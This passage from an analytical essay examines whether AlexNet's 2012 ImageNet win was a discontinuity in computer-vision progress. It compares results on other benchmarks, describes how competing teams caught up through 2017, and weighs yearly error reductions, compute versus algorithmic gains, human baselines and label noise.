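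The factor of 44 has weak points. Hernandez and Brown set "AlexNet's level" at a top-5 error of 20.9%, which a modern reimplementation reached using one crop of each photograph, but the original did better. Their AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. They leave out the computation used to discover the design, and EfficientNet's designers found theirs partly by automated search, which uses a great deal of it. These problems don't change the main point that better network design can stand in for faster chips, but nobody knew such a design in 2012, and the GPU made up for the lack of it.

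Most of the ingredients had existed for some time before the contest.

| Ingredient | Available from |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained on labelled images | 1989 |
| CUDA, for programming GPUs | 2007 |
| The contest's first 1.26 million training photographs | 2010 |
| Rectified linear units in neural networks | 2010 |
| GTX 580 | late 2010 |
| IDSIA's flexible GPU program for deep convolutional networks | January 2011 |
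| Dropout | 2012 |

Only dropout was new in 2012. AlexNet overfitted without it, so a 2011 version would have been worse, though by an unknown amount. A smaller network might have worked without dropout. When Zeiler and Fergus halved the number of units in the first two fully connected layers of their rebuilt AlexNet, the top-5 error rose only from 18.1% to 18.8%. The smaller version's top-1 error was 40.3% on its training images and 41.7% on new ones, so very little overfitting remained. Zeiler and Fergus still used dropout in that experiment, however, so the result only suggests that a smaller network could have done without it.

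A team with two GTX 580s could therefore have entered a deep convolutional network in the 2011 contest, and it would quite possibly have beaten Xerox's 25.8% error rate. None of the four teams that year did so. Some of the drop in error in 2012 had thus been achievable for about a year.

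## Whether other vision benchmarks showed a jump

Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting AlexNet on contest photographs, so its lead might have been specific to the contest. If features learned by a network were better in general, results on other photograph collections should have improved too. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recall a vigorous debate at the ILSVRC 2012 workshop, mainly about how far AlexNet's result would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC images.

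### Ten thousand ImageNet categories

Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with a sixth convolutional layer on a larger part of ImageNet, with 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories. Researchers conventionally train on half of these photographs and test on the other half. The table shows how often each model's first guess was right. Sánchez and colleagues list most of the earlier scores.

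| Date | Method | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Bag of visual words | 6.4% |
| 2011 | Fisher vectors | 16.7% |
| 2012 | Fisher vectors, better balance of training examples | 19.1% |
| October 2012 | Fisher vectors with colour | 21.9% |
| December 2012 | AlexNet with an extra layer | 32.6% |

AlexNet raised the record by 10.7 points, almost the same as the 10.3-point gain in 2011, when Fisher vectors replaced the bag of visual words. From 2010 to October 2012 the record rose by nearly 8 points a year, so AlexNet's gain equaled about a year and a half of progress. Excluding the fast first year, the record rose by about 4 points a year, and the gain equaled nearly three years of progress. Early progress was fast partly because the 2010 score came from a first attempt at a new task.

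Top-5 error fell from 60.9% to 40.9%, a relative reduction of 33%, close to the 36% reduction in the contest. The relative reduction in top-1 error was only 14%.

The first-guess comparison also favors AlexNet slightly, because Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged over photographs while the Fisher vector researchers averaged over categories. If a program gets 50% right in a category with 900 test photographs and 10% right in a category with 100, it is right on 46% of the photographs, but its average over the two categories is 30%. Programs tend to do better on large categories, which also supply more training examples, so averaging over photographs gives a higher score. Sánchez and colleagues confirmed that the averaging methods differed by writing to the researchers concerned. The 19.2% that Google's network scored in June 2012 is also an average over photographs, so the network may not have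 been ahead of the best Fisher vectors of that year.

### CIFAR-10 and MNIST

On the small images of CIFAR-10, the large drop came before the 2012 contest. In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA reported an error of 11.2% for an average of several convolutional networks, compared with 18.5% for the best result from any other group. That was 39% fewer errors, a slightly larger reduction than AlexNet achieved in the contest eight months later. IDSIA's best networks at the start of 2011 had an error of about 20%, which suggests that the record changed little during 2011 and then fell by 7 points at once. The small network that Krizhevsky and his co-authors tested on CIFAR-10 had an error of 11%, about the same as IDSIA's record. The same IDSIA method cut the error on NORB, a collection of toy pictures, from 5.0% to 2.7%.

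MNIST had little room left for a jump. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought error rates below 0.3% were already close to human performance. IDSIA's 2012 system misread 23 of the 10,000 test digits, down from 35 for the group's 2010 system. At this level, chance alone typically shifts a score by about five digits. Neural networks had held the MNIST record before 2012, so there was no switch from hand-designed to learned features on this benchmark.

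### Reusing a trained network

Caltech-101, Caltech-256, SUN-397 and PASCAL VOC had too few labelled photographs to train a network of AlexNet's size from scratch. In 2013 several groups found that they could train the network on ImageNet and reuse most of it on other benchmarks.

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained their own copy of AlexNet on the contest photographs and then froze its weights. They ran photographs from new collections through the network and described each one by the 4,096 outputs of a fully connected layer before the final 1,000-category layer, much as a Fisher vector would describe it. They then trained a linear classifier to recognize the new categories from these descriptions. For Caltech-101, which has 101 object categories and a background category, this meant learning about 418,000 weights instead of AlexNet's 61 million.

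The copy's top-1 error was slightly higher than the original's, at 42.9% compared with 40.7%, probably because the group left out the recolouring of training photographs. Donahue and colleagues published their software and the trained weights. An ordinary eight-core computer could process about 40 photographs a second, or the roughly 9,000 pictures in Caltech-101 in less than four minutes, so a laboratory without GPUs could use what the network had learned.

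The table gives the gains that Donahue and colleagues claimed in October 2013, as the share of test pictures labelled correctly.

| Task | Earlier score | Reused network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 objects, 30 training images per category | 84.3% | 86.9% | 2.6 |
| Species of bird | 56.8% | 65.0% | 8.2 |
| Office objects seen by webcam, training mostly on shop photographs | 58.9% | 82.1% | 23.3 |
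| SUN-397 scenes, 50 training images per category | 38.0% | 40.9% | 2.9 |

The gain on birds depended on combining the reused network with an existing system that first locates the parts of the bird. Without that system, one description of the whole bird and a simple classifier scored 58.8%, only 2 points above the earlier best. The webcam task had the largest gain because it tests how well a program handles a change of camera and background. Older descriptions of the same object differed a great deal between a shop's product photograph and a webcam picture, while the network's differed much less.

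### Caltech-101 and Caltech-256

The previous Caltech-101 record, 84.3%, was set in 2009 by a system that combined five kinds of hand-designed features. Four years later, the reused network beat it by 2.6 points. This was a modest gain, though larger than the 0.7 points by which the network's score typically varied with the choice of training photographs. With one training photograph per category, the network was still right 33% of the time.

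A two-layer convolutional network scored only 65.5% on Caltech-101 in 2009. Donahue and colleagues attribute their network's 21-point lead over it to greater depth. But the eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus trained from scratch scored 46.5%, so depth without extra photographs lowered accuracy. The lead more likely came from training on ImageNet photographs. Donahue and colleagues also found that features from an untrained network with random weights worked about as well as traditional hand-designed ones, though they published no score for this test. Some of the advantage over older systems may therefore come from the layered design itself.

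Caltech-256 has more categories and harder photographs, and its records form the fullest yearly series among these benchmarks. The table shows the highest published share of correct first guesses up to each date, mostly from Sánchez and colleagues' list. The two columns are for different numbers of training photographs per category, which affect the scores.

| Date | 30 training images | 45 training images | System behind the latest record |
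|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 34.1% | – | bag of visual words |
| 2008 | 42.7% | – | nearest neighbours on several features |
| 2009 | 45.8% | 37.5% | many features combined; sparse coding |
| 2010 | 45.8% | 45.3% | improved coding of descriptors |
| 2011 | 45.8% | 49.3% | about a million patches per image |
| 2012 | 48.0% | 51.9% | three layers of learned coding |
| 2013 | 49.4% | 54.3% | Fisher vectors with colour |
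| November 2013 | – | 72.7% | network pretrained on ImageNet |

The 45-image column starts low because the group with the best 30-image score in 2009 did not report a 45-image score. From 2010 to 2013 the 45-image record rose by 3 points a year. The pretrained network of Zeiler and Fergus then added 18.4 points, about six years of progress at that rate. This clear jump removed 40% of the remaining errors, a slightly larger share than AlexNet removed in the contest. The jump came a year after AlexNet's result, and most of the network's training photographs came from ImageNet.

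In the 30-image column, the record rose by 11.7 points between 2007 and 2009, when researchers were still learning to combine features on a new benchmark, and by only 3.6 points over the next four years.

### SUN-397

SUN-397 contains about 100,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, such as abbeys, diners and stadiums. The task is to name the place as a whole, which AlexNet had not been trained to do. The collection's creators scored 38.0% in 2010 by combining twelve kinds of features. Donahue and colleagues reported 40.9% and treated the 2010 score as the best earlier result.

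On scenes, AlexNet's features brought no jump in 2013. Donahue and colleagues reused the network with its weights frozen and scored 6.3 points below the record. Sánchez and colleagues had set that record, 47.2%, with Fisher vectors of SIFT and colour descriptors, and had scored 43.3% with SIFT alone. Hand-designed features had raised the record by about 3 points a year since 2010. Adapting AlexNet's weights to scenes might have closed some of the gap.

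### PASCAL VOC classification

PASCAL VOC ran a new contest with new photographs each year, so the winning scores from different years do not form a trend. The 2007 photographs remained a common benchmark because their correct labels were public. Scores are mean average precision.

The winners of the 2007 contest scored 59.4. The best result rose to 63.5 in 2009, from a system that also ran an object detector on every picture, and to 64.0 in 2010, although Sánchez and colleagues got only 58.1 when they rebuilt the 2010 method. Their own Fisher vectors with colour reached 63.9 in 2013. Another 2010 system scored 66.7 by using the tags that people had attached to the photographs, but 53.1 without them. Excluding that system, the record rose by about 1.5 points a year until 2010 and then stalled.

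Pretrained networks did not immediately end this stall. Zeiler and Fergus's network fell 3.2 points short of the best published result on PASCAL VOC. They had not adapted the network to the task, and they suspected that VOC's photographs were too different from ImageNet's. ImageNet's photographs tend to show one object in the centre, while VOC's are more cluttered and often have several labels.

### Fisher vectors and networks under the same conditions

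These comparisons set a network with all its tricks against older systems without them. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) set out to compare the two approaches under the same conditions. The Oxford group trained three networks on the contest photographs. The fastest resembled AlexNet and took five days on one GPU, and the slowest took three weeks. The group also built an improved Fisher vector system, whose standard version described each photograph with 327,680 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a network. It fed both kinds of description to the same kind of linear classifier.

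The group then tested both approaches with each picture alone, with its mirror image added, and with ten crops of the kind AlexNet averaged over. Altered copies helped the Fisher vectors about as much as they helped the networks. Earlier comparisons that used altered copies only for the neural network, including the one between AlexNet and Oxford's Fisher network, therefore overstated how much of the gap came from the neural network itself.

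Chatfield and colleagues also found that they could shorten the network's list of 4,096 numbers considerably without losing accuracy. Their pretrained networks were competitive with the best results published by May 2014 on PASCAL VOC classification, and used less additional training data.

Although the experiment processed the pictures the same way for both methods, the networks still had far more training data. They were first trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector system learned only from the small target collection.

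Scores kept rising quickly as networks grew. Later in 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman) reported results from networks with 16 and 19 layers. On Caltech-256 they beat Chatfield and colleagues by 8.6 points, almost three times the yearly gain before pretrained networks.

### PASCAL VOC detection

In detection, a program must find every object of 20 kinds in a picture and draw a box around each. Girshick and colleagues describe progress on this task between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to successful methods. Jitendra Malik, who had suggested PASCAL VOC to Hinton in 2011 as a test for neural networks, was one of the four researchers who developed their new method, R-CNN.

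R-CNN uses an existing program to propose about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through AlexNet, which produces 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier for each kind of object scores the region, and R-CNN discards any region that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one of the same kind. This took 13 seconds per picture on a GPU and 53 on a CPU.

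VOC had too few labelled boxes to train AlexNet, so the group pretrained it on the contest photographs. They then replaced the 1,000-category output layer with one for the 20 VOC categories plus background, and continued training on the stretched regions at a tenth of the original learning rate, a stage called fine-tuning.

On the 2010 photographs, four strong earlier systems scored 33.4, 35.1, 39.7 and 40.4. R-CNN scored 53.7, which was 13.3 points above the best of them. The system that scored 35.1 used the same proposed regions as R-CNN but described them with a bag of visual words. Without its final box-correction step, R-CNN scored 50.2, so changing the features and classifier added about 15 points.

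The group also tested its method one step at a time on the 2007 photographs.

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Standard detector with hand-designed features | 33.7 |
| R-CNN, pretrained on ImageNet only | 46.2 |
| R-CNN, also fine-tuned on VOC | 54.2 |
| R-CNN, with a final correction of the boxes | 58.5 |
| The same, with a 16-layer network by Simonyan and Zisserman | 66.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the network had not been trained on any VOC images, but it was already 12.5 points ahead of the standard detector. Fine-tuning added 8 points, and replacing AlexNet with a deeper network in 2014 added almost as much.

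Using a convolutional network did not guarantee a gain. Another group trained one to predict box positions directly and scored 30.5 on the same photographs, below the standard detector. R-CNN worked because it used an older program to search for regions and the network only to recognise what was in them. Researchers found this combination about a year after the 2012 contest.

### Labelled images and the timing of the jumps

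The table lists the benchmarks by number of labelled training images. Detection scores are mean average precision, and all other scores are accuracy.

| Benchmark | Training images | Network trained on | Date | Best earlier score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10,184 categories | about 4.5 million | the benchmark | December 2012 | 21.9 | 32.6 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | the benchmark | February 2012 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
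| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | the benchmark | February 2012 | 81.5 | 88.8 |
| SUN-397 | 19,850 | ImageNet | October 2013 | 47.2 | 40.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 11,520 | ImageNet | November 2013 | 54.3 | 72.7 |
| VOC detection | about 10,000 | ImageNet, then VOC | November 2013 | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| Caltech-101 | about 3,000 | ImageNet | October 2013 | 84.3 | 86.9 |

By the end of 2012, networks trained directly on the benchmark had the best results on collections with 50,000 images or more. Gains on smaller collections came only in late 2013, after researchers had worked out how to reuse what a network had learned from ImageNet. The amount of labelled data therefore largely explains when networks overtook other methods.

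The number of images does not explain how much each benchmark gained. SUN-397 had more training images than Caltech-256 but gained nothing from the reused network, while Caltech-256 had the largest gain in the table. Zeiler and Fergus thought the Caltech collections did well because their pictures resemble ImageNet's. Donahue and colleagues had expected difficulty with SUN-397 because its scenes resemble ImageNet's pictures less. Task difficulty also matters. MNIST has about as many images as CIFAR-10, but a network with 60,000 weights could already classify its digits well in 1998.

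The 2013 gains on other benchmarks show that AlexNet's advantage extended beyond the ImageNet contest. They are not separate discoveries, though, because all of them came from networks modelled on AlexNet and trained on the same 1.2 million photographs. The CIFAR-10 result is more independent, since IDSIA obtained it with a different network months before the contest.

Part of each 2013 gain also came from the extra training photographs, which older methods could have used. Training with a million Flickr pictures had raised Xerox's Fisher vector score on PASCAL VOC 2010 by 7.1 points. The Fisher vector systems scored on Caltech-256 and SUN-397 trained on those collections alone. The 18.4-point jump on Caltech-256 therefore reflects both a better method and about a hundred times as many labelled photographs, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

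## How rivals caught up and how fast error fell from 2013 to 2017

AlexNet's lead lasted one year. In the 2013 contest, 18 teams entered the classification task, and nine had a lower error than the 16.4% that won in 2012. Clarifai, a new company run by Matthew Zeiler of Zeiler and Fergus, won with 11.7%. Sixteen of the 18 teams used convolutional networks, compared with one of six the year before.

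### The nine teams that beat AlexNet's score

ImageNet's 2013 results page includes each team's description of its own method. The table shows the best entry that each of the nine teams trained without outside images.

| Team | Top-5 error | Main changes or additions |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.7% | better layer sizes, several networks averaged |
| National University of Singapore | 13.0% | larger networks combined with a hand-designed system |
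| Zeiler and Fergus, New York University | 13.5% | five networks of four designs |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6% | more kinds of altered photograph, networks at several resolutions |
| OverFeat, New York University | 14.2% | seven networks, photographs viewed at many positions and scales |
| University of Amsterdam | 14.3% | networks with 76 million weights, 300 passes through the data |
| Adobe and University of Illinois | 15.2% | six networks with more filters, extra crops of the most noticeable areas |
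| Oxford | 15.2% | one network combined with a Fisher network |
| Microsoft Research and Harbin Institute of Technology | 16.1% | broad categories learned before narrow ones |

Clarifai's network was only slightly bigger than AlexNet, with 65 million weights compared with 61 million. It trained for ten days on one GPU, while AlexNet had trained for five or six days on two. Both used the same random crops, mirror images and dropout. Yet a single Clarifai network had an error of 12.5%, while a single AlexNet had scored 18.2% on the validation images. Averaging several networks lowered the error by only another 0.8 points, so the improvement came mainly from a better single network.

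Clarifai credited its design to a visualisation technique that Zeiler had developed with Fergus. The technique traces a unit's strong response back through the layers to show which pixels caused it. When the two applied it to AlexNet, they saw that the first layer mostly picked up very fine and very coarse patterns and missed those in between. They replaced the 11 by 11 filters, which moved four pixels at a time, with 7 by 7 filters that moved two, a change the SuperVision team had not found in a year of trial and error.

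Howard, who entered alone as a consultant, kept AlexNet's general design but shifted the crops of the photographs further, changed their colours in more ways, and classified each test photograph at several sizes. He also briefly trained finished networks further on higher-resolution pictures, which cut the training time of the high-resolution versions by more than half. His error was almost the same as Zeiler and Fergus's.

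The University of Amsterdam also entered a version that ran on an iPhone 5s at two photographs a second. Its error was 16.6%, 0.2 points above SuperVision's winning score from the year before.

Some ideas made little difference. The team from Microsoft Research and Harbin had its network learn basic categories before fine distinctions such as dog breeds, which lowered its error from 16.09% to 16.05%.

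### Teams that switched methods

Amsterdam and Oxford had both entered hand-designed features in 2012. The table compares them with the University of Tokyo, which continued with Fisher vectors.

| Group | 2012 | 2013 | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 52% |
| Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 44% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 7% |

The Amsterdam and Oxford groups finished behind Tokyo in 2012. A year later, their errors were about ten percentage points lower than Tokyo's. The groups chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but a difference in general skill is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

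The Singapore team had won PASCAL VOC in 2012 with hand-designed features, and in 2013 it used both these and convolutional networks on ImageNet. Six convolutional networks together had an error of 15.0%. Adding the hand-designed system lowered this to 14.0%, and correcting the combined answers using similar training photographs lowered it to 13.3%. Retraining with the validation images included gave the final 13.0%.

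A joint team from IBM and the University of Illinois reported error rates of 66.3% for a classifier on hand-designed features, 20.8% for its convolutional networks and 20.7% for the two combined. The 66.3% figure exaggerates the advantage of convolutional networks, because other systems using hand-designed features had errors of 22% to 25% that year.

Seven of the 16 teams that used convolutional networks did worse than AlexNet. A team led from Microsoft Research and Peking University experimented with networks of about 120 million weights, twice as many as AlexNet, and its best entry had an error of 21.7%. Two entries from Orange Labs and a Beijing university followed AlexNet's general layout and scored 25.2%. A team from Saint Petersburg State University replaced its network's last layer with a different kind of classifier and got an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing. These teams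 had the published design, but their results also depended on how well they set up and ran the training.

### Why copying was quick

The Berkeley group that built DeCAF came close to reproducing AlexNet's result from the paper. It entered one network with AlexNet's architecture and training procedure, which had an error of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet. Berkeley attributed the gap to leaving out the recolouring of training photographs. The team said it had entered mainly to promote its free software, so it did not average several networks or try to improve the design.

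Krizhevsky and his colleagues had published the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Adobe wrote in its entry description that it had based its method on the Toronto paper, and Oxford, Amsterdam and several others named the same network as their model.

Krizhevsky also made his GPU program, cuda-convnet, public. The Singapore team thanked "Alex" for the core code. The team that scored 26.2% after two days of training had built its network on cuda-convnet, and the Microsoft and Peking team used it as a speed benchmark. Experts at IDSIA and Toronto had spent a long time writing such programs, and most of the 2013 teams could skip that step.

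Every entrant had access to the training photographs, and according to Russakovsky and colleagues, the classification data did not change after 2012. Teams could therefore spend the year between contests working with the same pictures the next contest would use, though the organisers kept the test labels secret.

The hardware was cheap by the standards of a research laboratory. Clarifai, Zeiler and Fergus, Amsterdam, IBM and several others trained each of their networks on one GPU, usually in one to two weeks. Google's June 2012 network had needed 1,000 machines, a setup few laboratories could have copied.

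By 2014 the software was also easier to use. Yangqing Jia of the Berkeley team had written Caffe, a free package for training convolutional networks, and Russakovsky and colleagues list it as a basis for at least four entries that year, including Oxford's. Researchers also moved between teams. Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who had worked on OverFeat in New York the year before, were both on the team for GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 entry.

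### The winners from 2014 to 2017

GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error of 6.7%. Google's engineers wanted a network with many layers that did not need an enormous amount of arithmetic. At each stage, the network applies filters of several sizes to the same input and joins the results, to respond to small and large patterns at once. Before the larger filters, it uses 1 by 1 filters to combine the incoming maps into fewer maps. For example, applying 32 filters of 5 by 5 to 192 maps takes 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. If 1 by 1 filters first reduce the 192 maps to 16, the total is 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872, about a tenth as many. GoogLeNet had 22 layers and about a twelfth of AlexNet's weights.

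In *Building a deeper understanding of images*, Google's announcement of the win, Szegedy explains that the team made an open submission, sharing the details of its method. The runner-up, Oxford, did the same. Its network of up to 19 layers used mostly small 3 by 3 filters and had an error of 7.3%. Microsoft Research and Howard both had errors of 8.1%. The four best teams were within 1.5 points of one another despite quite different designs, and all four were at least 3.6 points ahead of the previous year's winner.

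ResNet, from Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research, won in 2015 with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Adding layers had stopped helping beyond a certain depth. In the team's tests, an ordinary 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one, at 28.5% compared with 27.9%. It also did worse on its training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry the input of a small group of layers around the group and add it to the group's output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the group computes, the result is F(x) + x. When the best thing a group can do is leave x unchanged, it only has to learn to output zero, which is easier than learning to copy x. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0%, and the team went on to train a network with 152 layers.

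Trimps-Soushen, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won in 2016 with an error of 2.99%. It averaged the predictions of several networks whose designs others had published, including some derived from GoogLeNet and ResNet. In 2013 the same institute had entered a network with an error of 26.2%, the worst result that year among the teams using convolutional networks.

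SENet, from the Chinese company Momenta and the University of Oxford, won the last contest, in 2017, with 2.25% error. It adds a small calculation to each stage of an existing network. This calculation averages each map into one number, uses a small network to turn the averages into a weight between 0 and 1 for every map, and multiplies each map by its weight. If the picture as a whole looks like an animal, for example, SENet can strengthen the maps that respond to fur and weaken those that respond to metal edges.

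### The yearly cut in error

A fall of 9.4 points, like the one in 2012, was impossible by 2014, when the winning error was 6.7%. A percentage cut is a fairer way to compare the years:

yearly cut = (last year's error − this year's error) ÷ last year's error

For 2013 this gives (16.4 − 11.7) ÷ 16.4, or 29%.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | – | – |
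| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

Error fell by almost twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any other year, but the relative declines in 2014 and 2015 were larger. From 2012 to 2015, error fell by an average of 40% a year, slightly more than AlexNet's 36% reduction.

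If the winning error had kept falling at the 2010–2011 rate of 9% a year, it would have gone from 25.8% in 2011 to about 15% in 2017. If the old rate had resumed after AlexNet cut the error to 16.4% in 2012, the 2017 figure would have been about 10.5%. The actual figure was 2.25%, so a single jump cannot account for the fall. On the percentage measure, AlexNet looks like the first year of a faster rate of improvement, which lasted until 2015 and then slowed. In this respect, 2012 resembles the start of series B in the invented example more than the jump in series A.

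The best single networks show the same pattern, so averaging several networks did not produce it. Their errors were 18.2% for AlexNet, 12.5% for Clarifai, 7.9% for GoogLeNet and 4.5% for ResNet, which are successive cuts of 31%, 37% and 43%. The Clarifai figure is from the test images and the others are from the validation images.

The earlier rate is the weak part of the comparison because it depends on only two contests. Between 2010 and 2011, XRCE cut its own error by 23% and the University of Tokyo cut its error by 19%. If those rates represent the pace before AlexNet better than the winners' 9%, the later pace was less than twice as fast, instead of more than four times. However, both laboratories were partly catching up with the 2010 winner. The best hand-designed entry of 2013 had improved on the 2011 record by only about 7% a year, so there is no sign that the older methods were about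 to improve faster.

Classification error fell faster after 2012, but error in the contest's localisation task, in which programs also had to draw a box around the object, did not. The best localisation error with the supplied images was 42.5% in 2011, 34.2% in 2012, 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014, which gives relative yearly cuts of 20%, 13% and 15%. The largest cut came in AlexNet's year, but that figure is unreliable because only two teams had entered in 2011.

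### More entrants

The 2013 contest drew 24 teams across all its tasks, more than the 21 of the previous three years combined. In 2014, 36 teams submitted 123 entries, and NVIDIA supplied computing resources to participants. More entrants can lower the winning error even if the typical team gets no better, because the best of 36 attempts is likely to beat the best of six.

The typical team did improve, though. The median error of each team's best classification entry on the supplied images was about 27% in 2012, 18% in 2013 and between 14% and 15% in 2014. It fell about 35% in 2013, more than the winner's 29%, as might be expected when most teams were adopting the winning method. In 2014 the median fell by less than a fifth, while the winner's error fell by 43%. The leading groups were by then improving faster than the rest, so the number of imitators explains little of GoogLeNet's result.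 The large companies and experienced laboratories that had joined or switched to neural networks probably contributed more.

Private investment in AI start-ups also grew, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite. AlexNet's success was one reason for this growth, so the 2012 drop in error may have contributed to the faster improvement afterwards.

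### More computation

The computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, but the largest runs by 2018 included systems for playing board games and video games. The computation used by the contest's networks grew much less. One Clarifai network took about ten GPU-days to train, compared with ten to twelve for AlexNet, so the 29% cut in error in 2013 required little or no extra training time. However, Clarifai did not name its GPU and may have used a faster one. ResNet's 152-layer network needed about fifteen times as much arithmetic per photograph as AlexNet.

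Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how much of the later progress came from computation. Using 124 networks tested on the contest's photographs, they fitted a formula that predicts top-1 accuracy from training computation, the number of training images and the year. The year stands in for better algorithms, meaning anything that raises accuracy with the same computation and data.

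The credit for each cause depends on the order in which the calculation changes them, because the formula is not a simple sum. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 60%. Better algorithms alone would raise it to 68%, more computation alone to 64%, and both together to 76%. If the algorithms change first, each cause adds 8 points. If computation changes first, it adds 4 and the algorithms add 12. Averaging the two orders gives the algorithms 10 of the 16 points and computation 6. These averages are called Shapley values.

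Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of the gain in accuracy from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the 2015 winner, to algorithms and 35% to computation. They put the total gain at 23.7 points, but their comparisons of both networks with later ones imply about 14, so 23.7 is probably a misprint. Both networks trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the number of images did not contribute to the gain. Contest entries that also used outside images did only slightly better. SuperVision's error was 1.1 points lower with them in 2012, and Clarifai's was 0.5 points lower in 2013. In 2014, when the organisers first ranked such entries separately, the best of them had an error of 11.4%, well behind GoogLeNet.

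### Better algorithms

Hernandez and Brown calculated that GoogLeNet already needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 11 times fewer passes through the training photographs, though each pass took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic. In 2015, batch normalisation cut the computation needed to reach the accuracy of a GoogLeNet-type network by a factor of 14. The method rescales the numbers inside a network during training to keep them in a steady range, and ResNet used it throughout.

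The 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown found between 2012 and 2019 amounts to a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over that period. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving every nine months, but their 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 months includes the 16-month figure.

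The two estimates differ partly because the result depends on the accuracy that a network must reach. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy and less than one month for 88%. Early networks could reach a low target with moderately more computation, but they might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a high one. AlexNet's accuracy is a low target for later networks, so measuring against it tends to understate progress.

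Neither study can settle whether progress jumped in 2012. Hernandez and Brown start their count with AlexNet and do not measure how much computation it saved compared with earlier systems. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress because they had too few early networks to estimate a rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the rate really was constant. The studies do support the view that better design reduced error more than computation did between 2012 and 2015.

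### Human scores

By 2014 the winning error rates were low enough to compare with people's. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the 1,000 category names, each with 13 example pictures. After practising, two people labelled test photographs at about one a minute, choosing up to five categories for each. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a more casual test, in which five people tried a similar page without practice.

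| Who | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five untrained people, middle score | none | not reported | 19% |
| Annotator 2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet | – | 1,500 | 6.8% |
| Annotator 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% |

Annotator 1 made fewer errors than GoogLeNet on the same 1,500 photographs, by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time. ResNet's 3.57% error in 2015 was lower than the annotator's 5.1%. With a sample of that size, chance could move the annotator's score by about one percentage point either way, and ResNet's error is just outside that range.

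According to AI Impacts, machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of untrained humans, then three years, from AlexNet to ResNet, to reach the level of trained humans. The first period is counted from LeNet in 1998, which recognized digits and was never applied to the ImageNet task, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the pace changed.

The 5.1% is one person's score, so it is weak evidence of the limit of human ability. Annotator 1 made over a third of their mistakes by confusing similar dogs, monkeys, birds or snakes, and about a quarter by not realising that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of the annotator's, came from missing small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photographs that people had altered with colour filters. The two annotators did not always make the same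 mistakes. On 204 photographs that both had labelled, at least one was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 4.9%.

### Errors that no program could avoid

The labels limited how far the winning error could fall. About a quarter of GoogLeNet's mistakes were on photographs with several objects from the contest's list, often more than five, where nothing in the picture showed which one the label named. These mistakes were on about 1.6% of all the photographs. A better program can guess which object a labeller would have chosen, but not always correctly.

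Wrong labels add to this, and estimates of their share range from 0.3% to over 6%. The winning error in 2017, 2.25%, was well below the higher estimate. This is possible because a program has five guesses, and a wrong label often names something similar to the real object or something else in the picture. A program trained on similar labels may also learn the labellers' habits.

The limit makes late progress look slower than it was. If, for illustration, no program could ever match the labels of 1% of the photographs, subtracting that 1% from every winning error would give the avoidable error. Measured this way, the yearly cut would rise from 47% to 55% in 2015, from 16% to 23% in 2016, and from 25% to 37% in 2017. AlexNet's cut would barely change, from 36% to 38%.

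## How many years of earlier progress the 2012 result was worth

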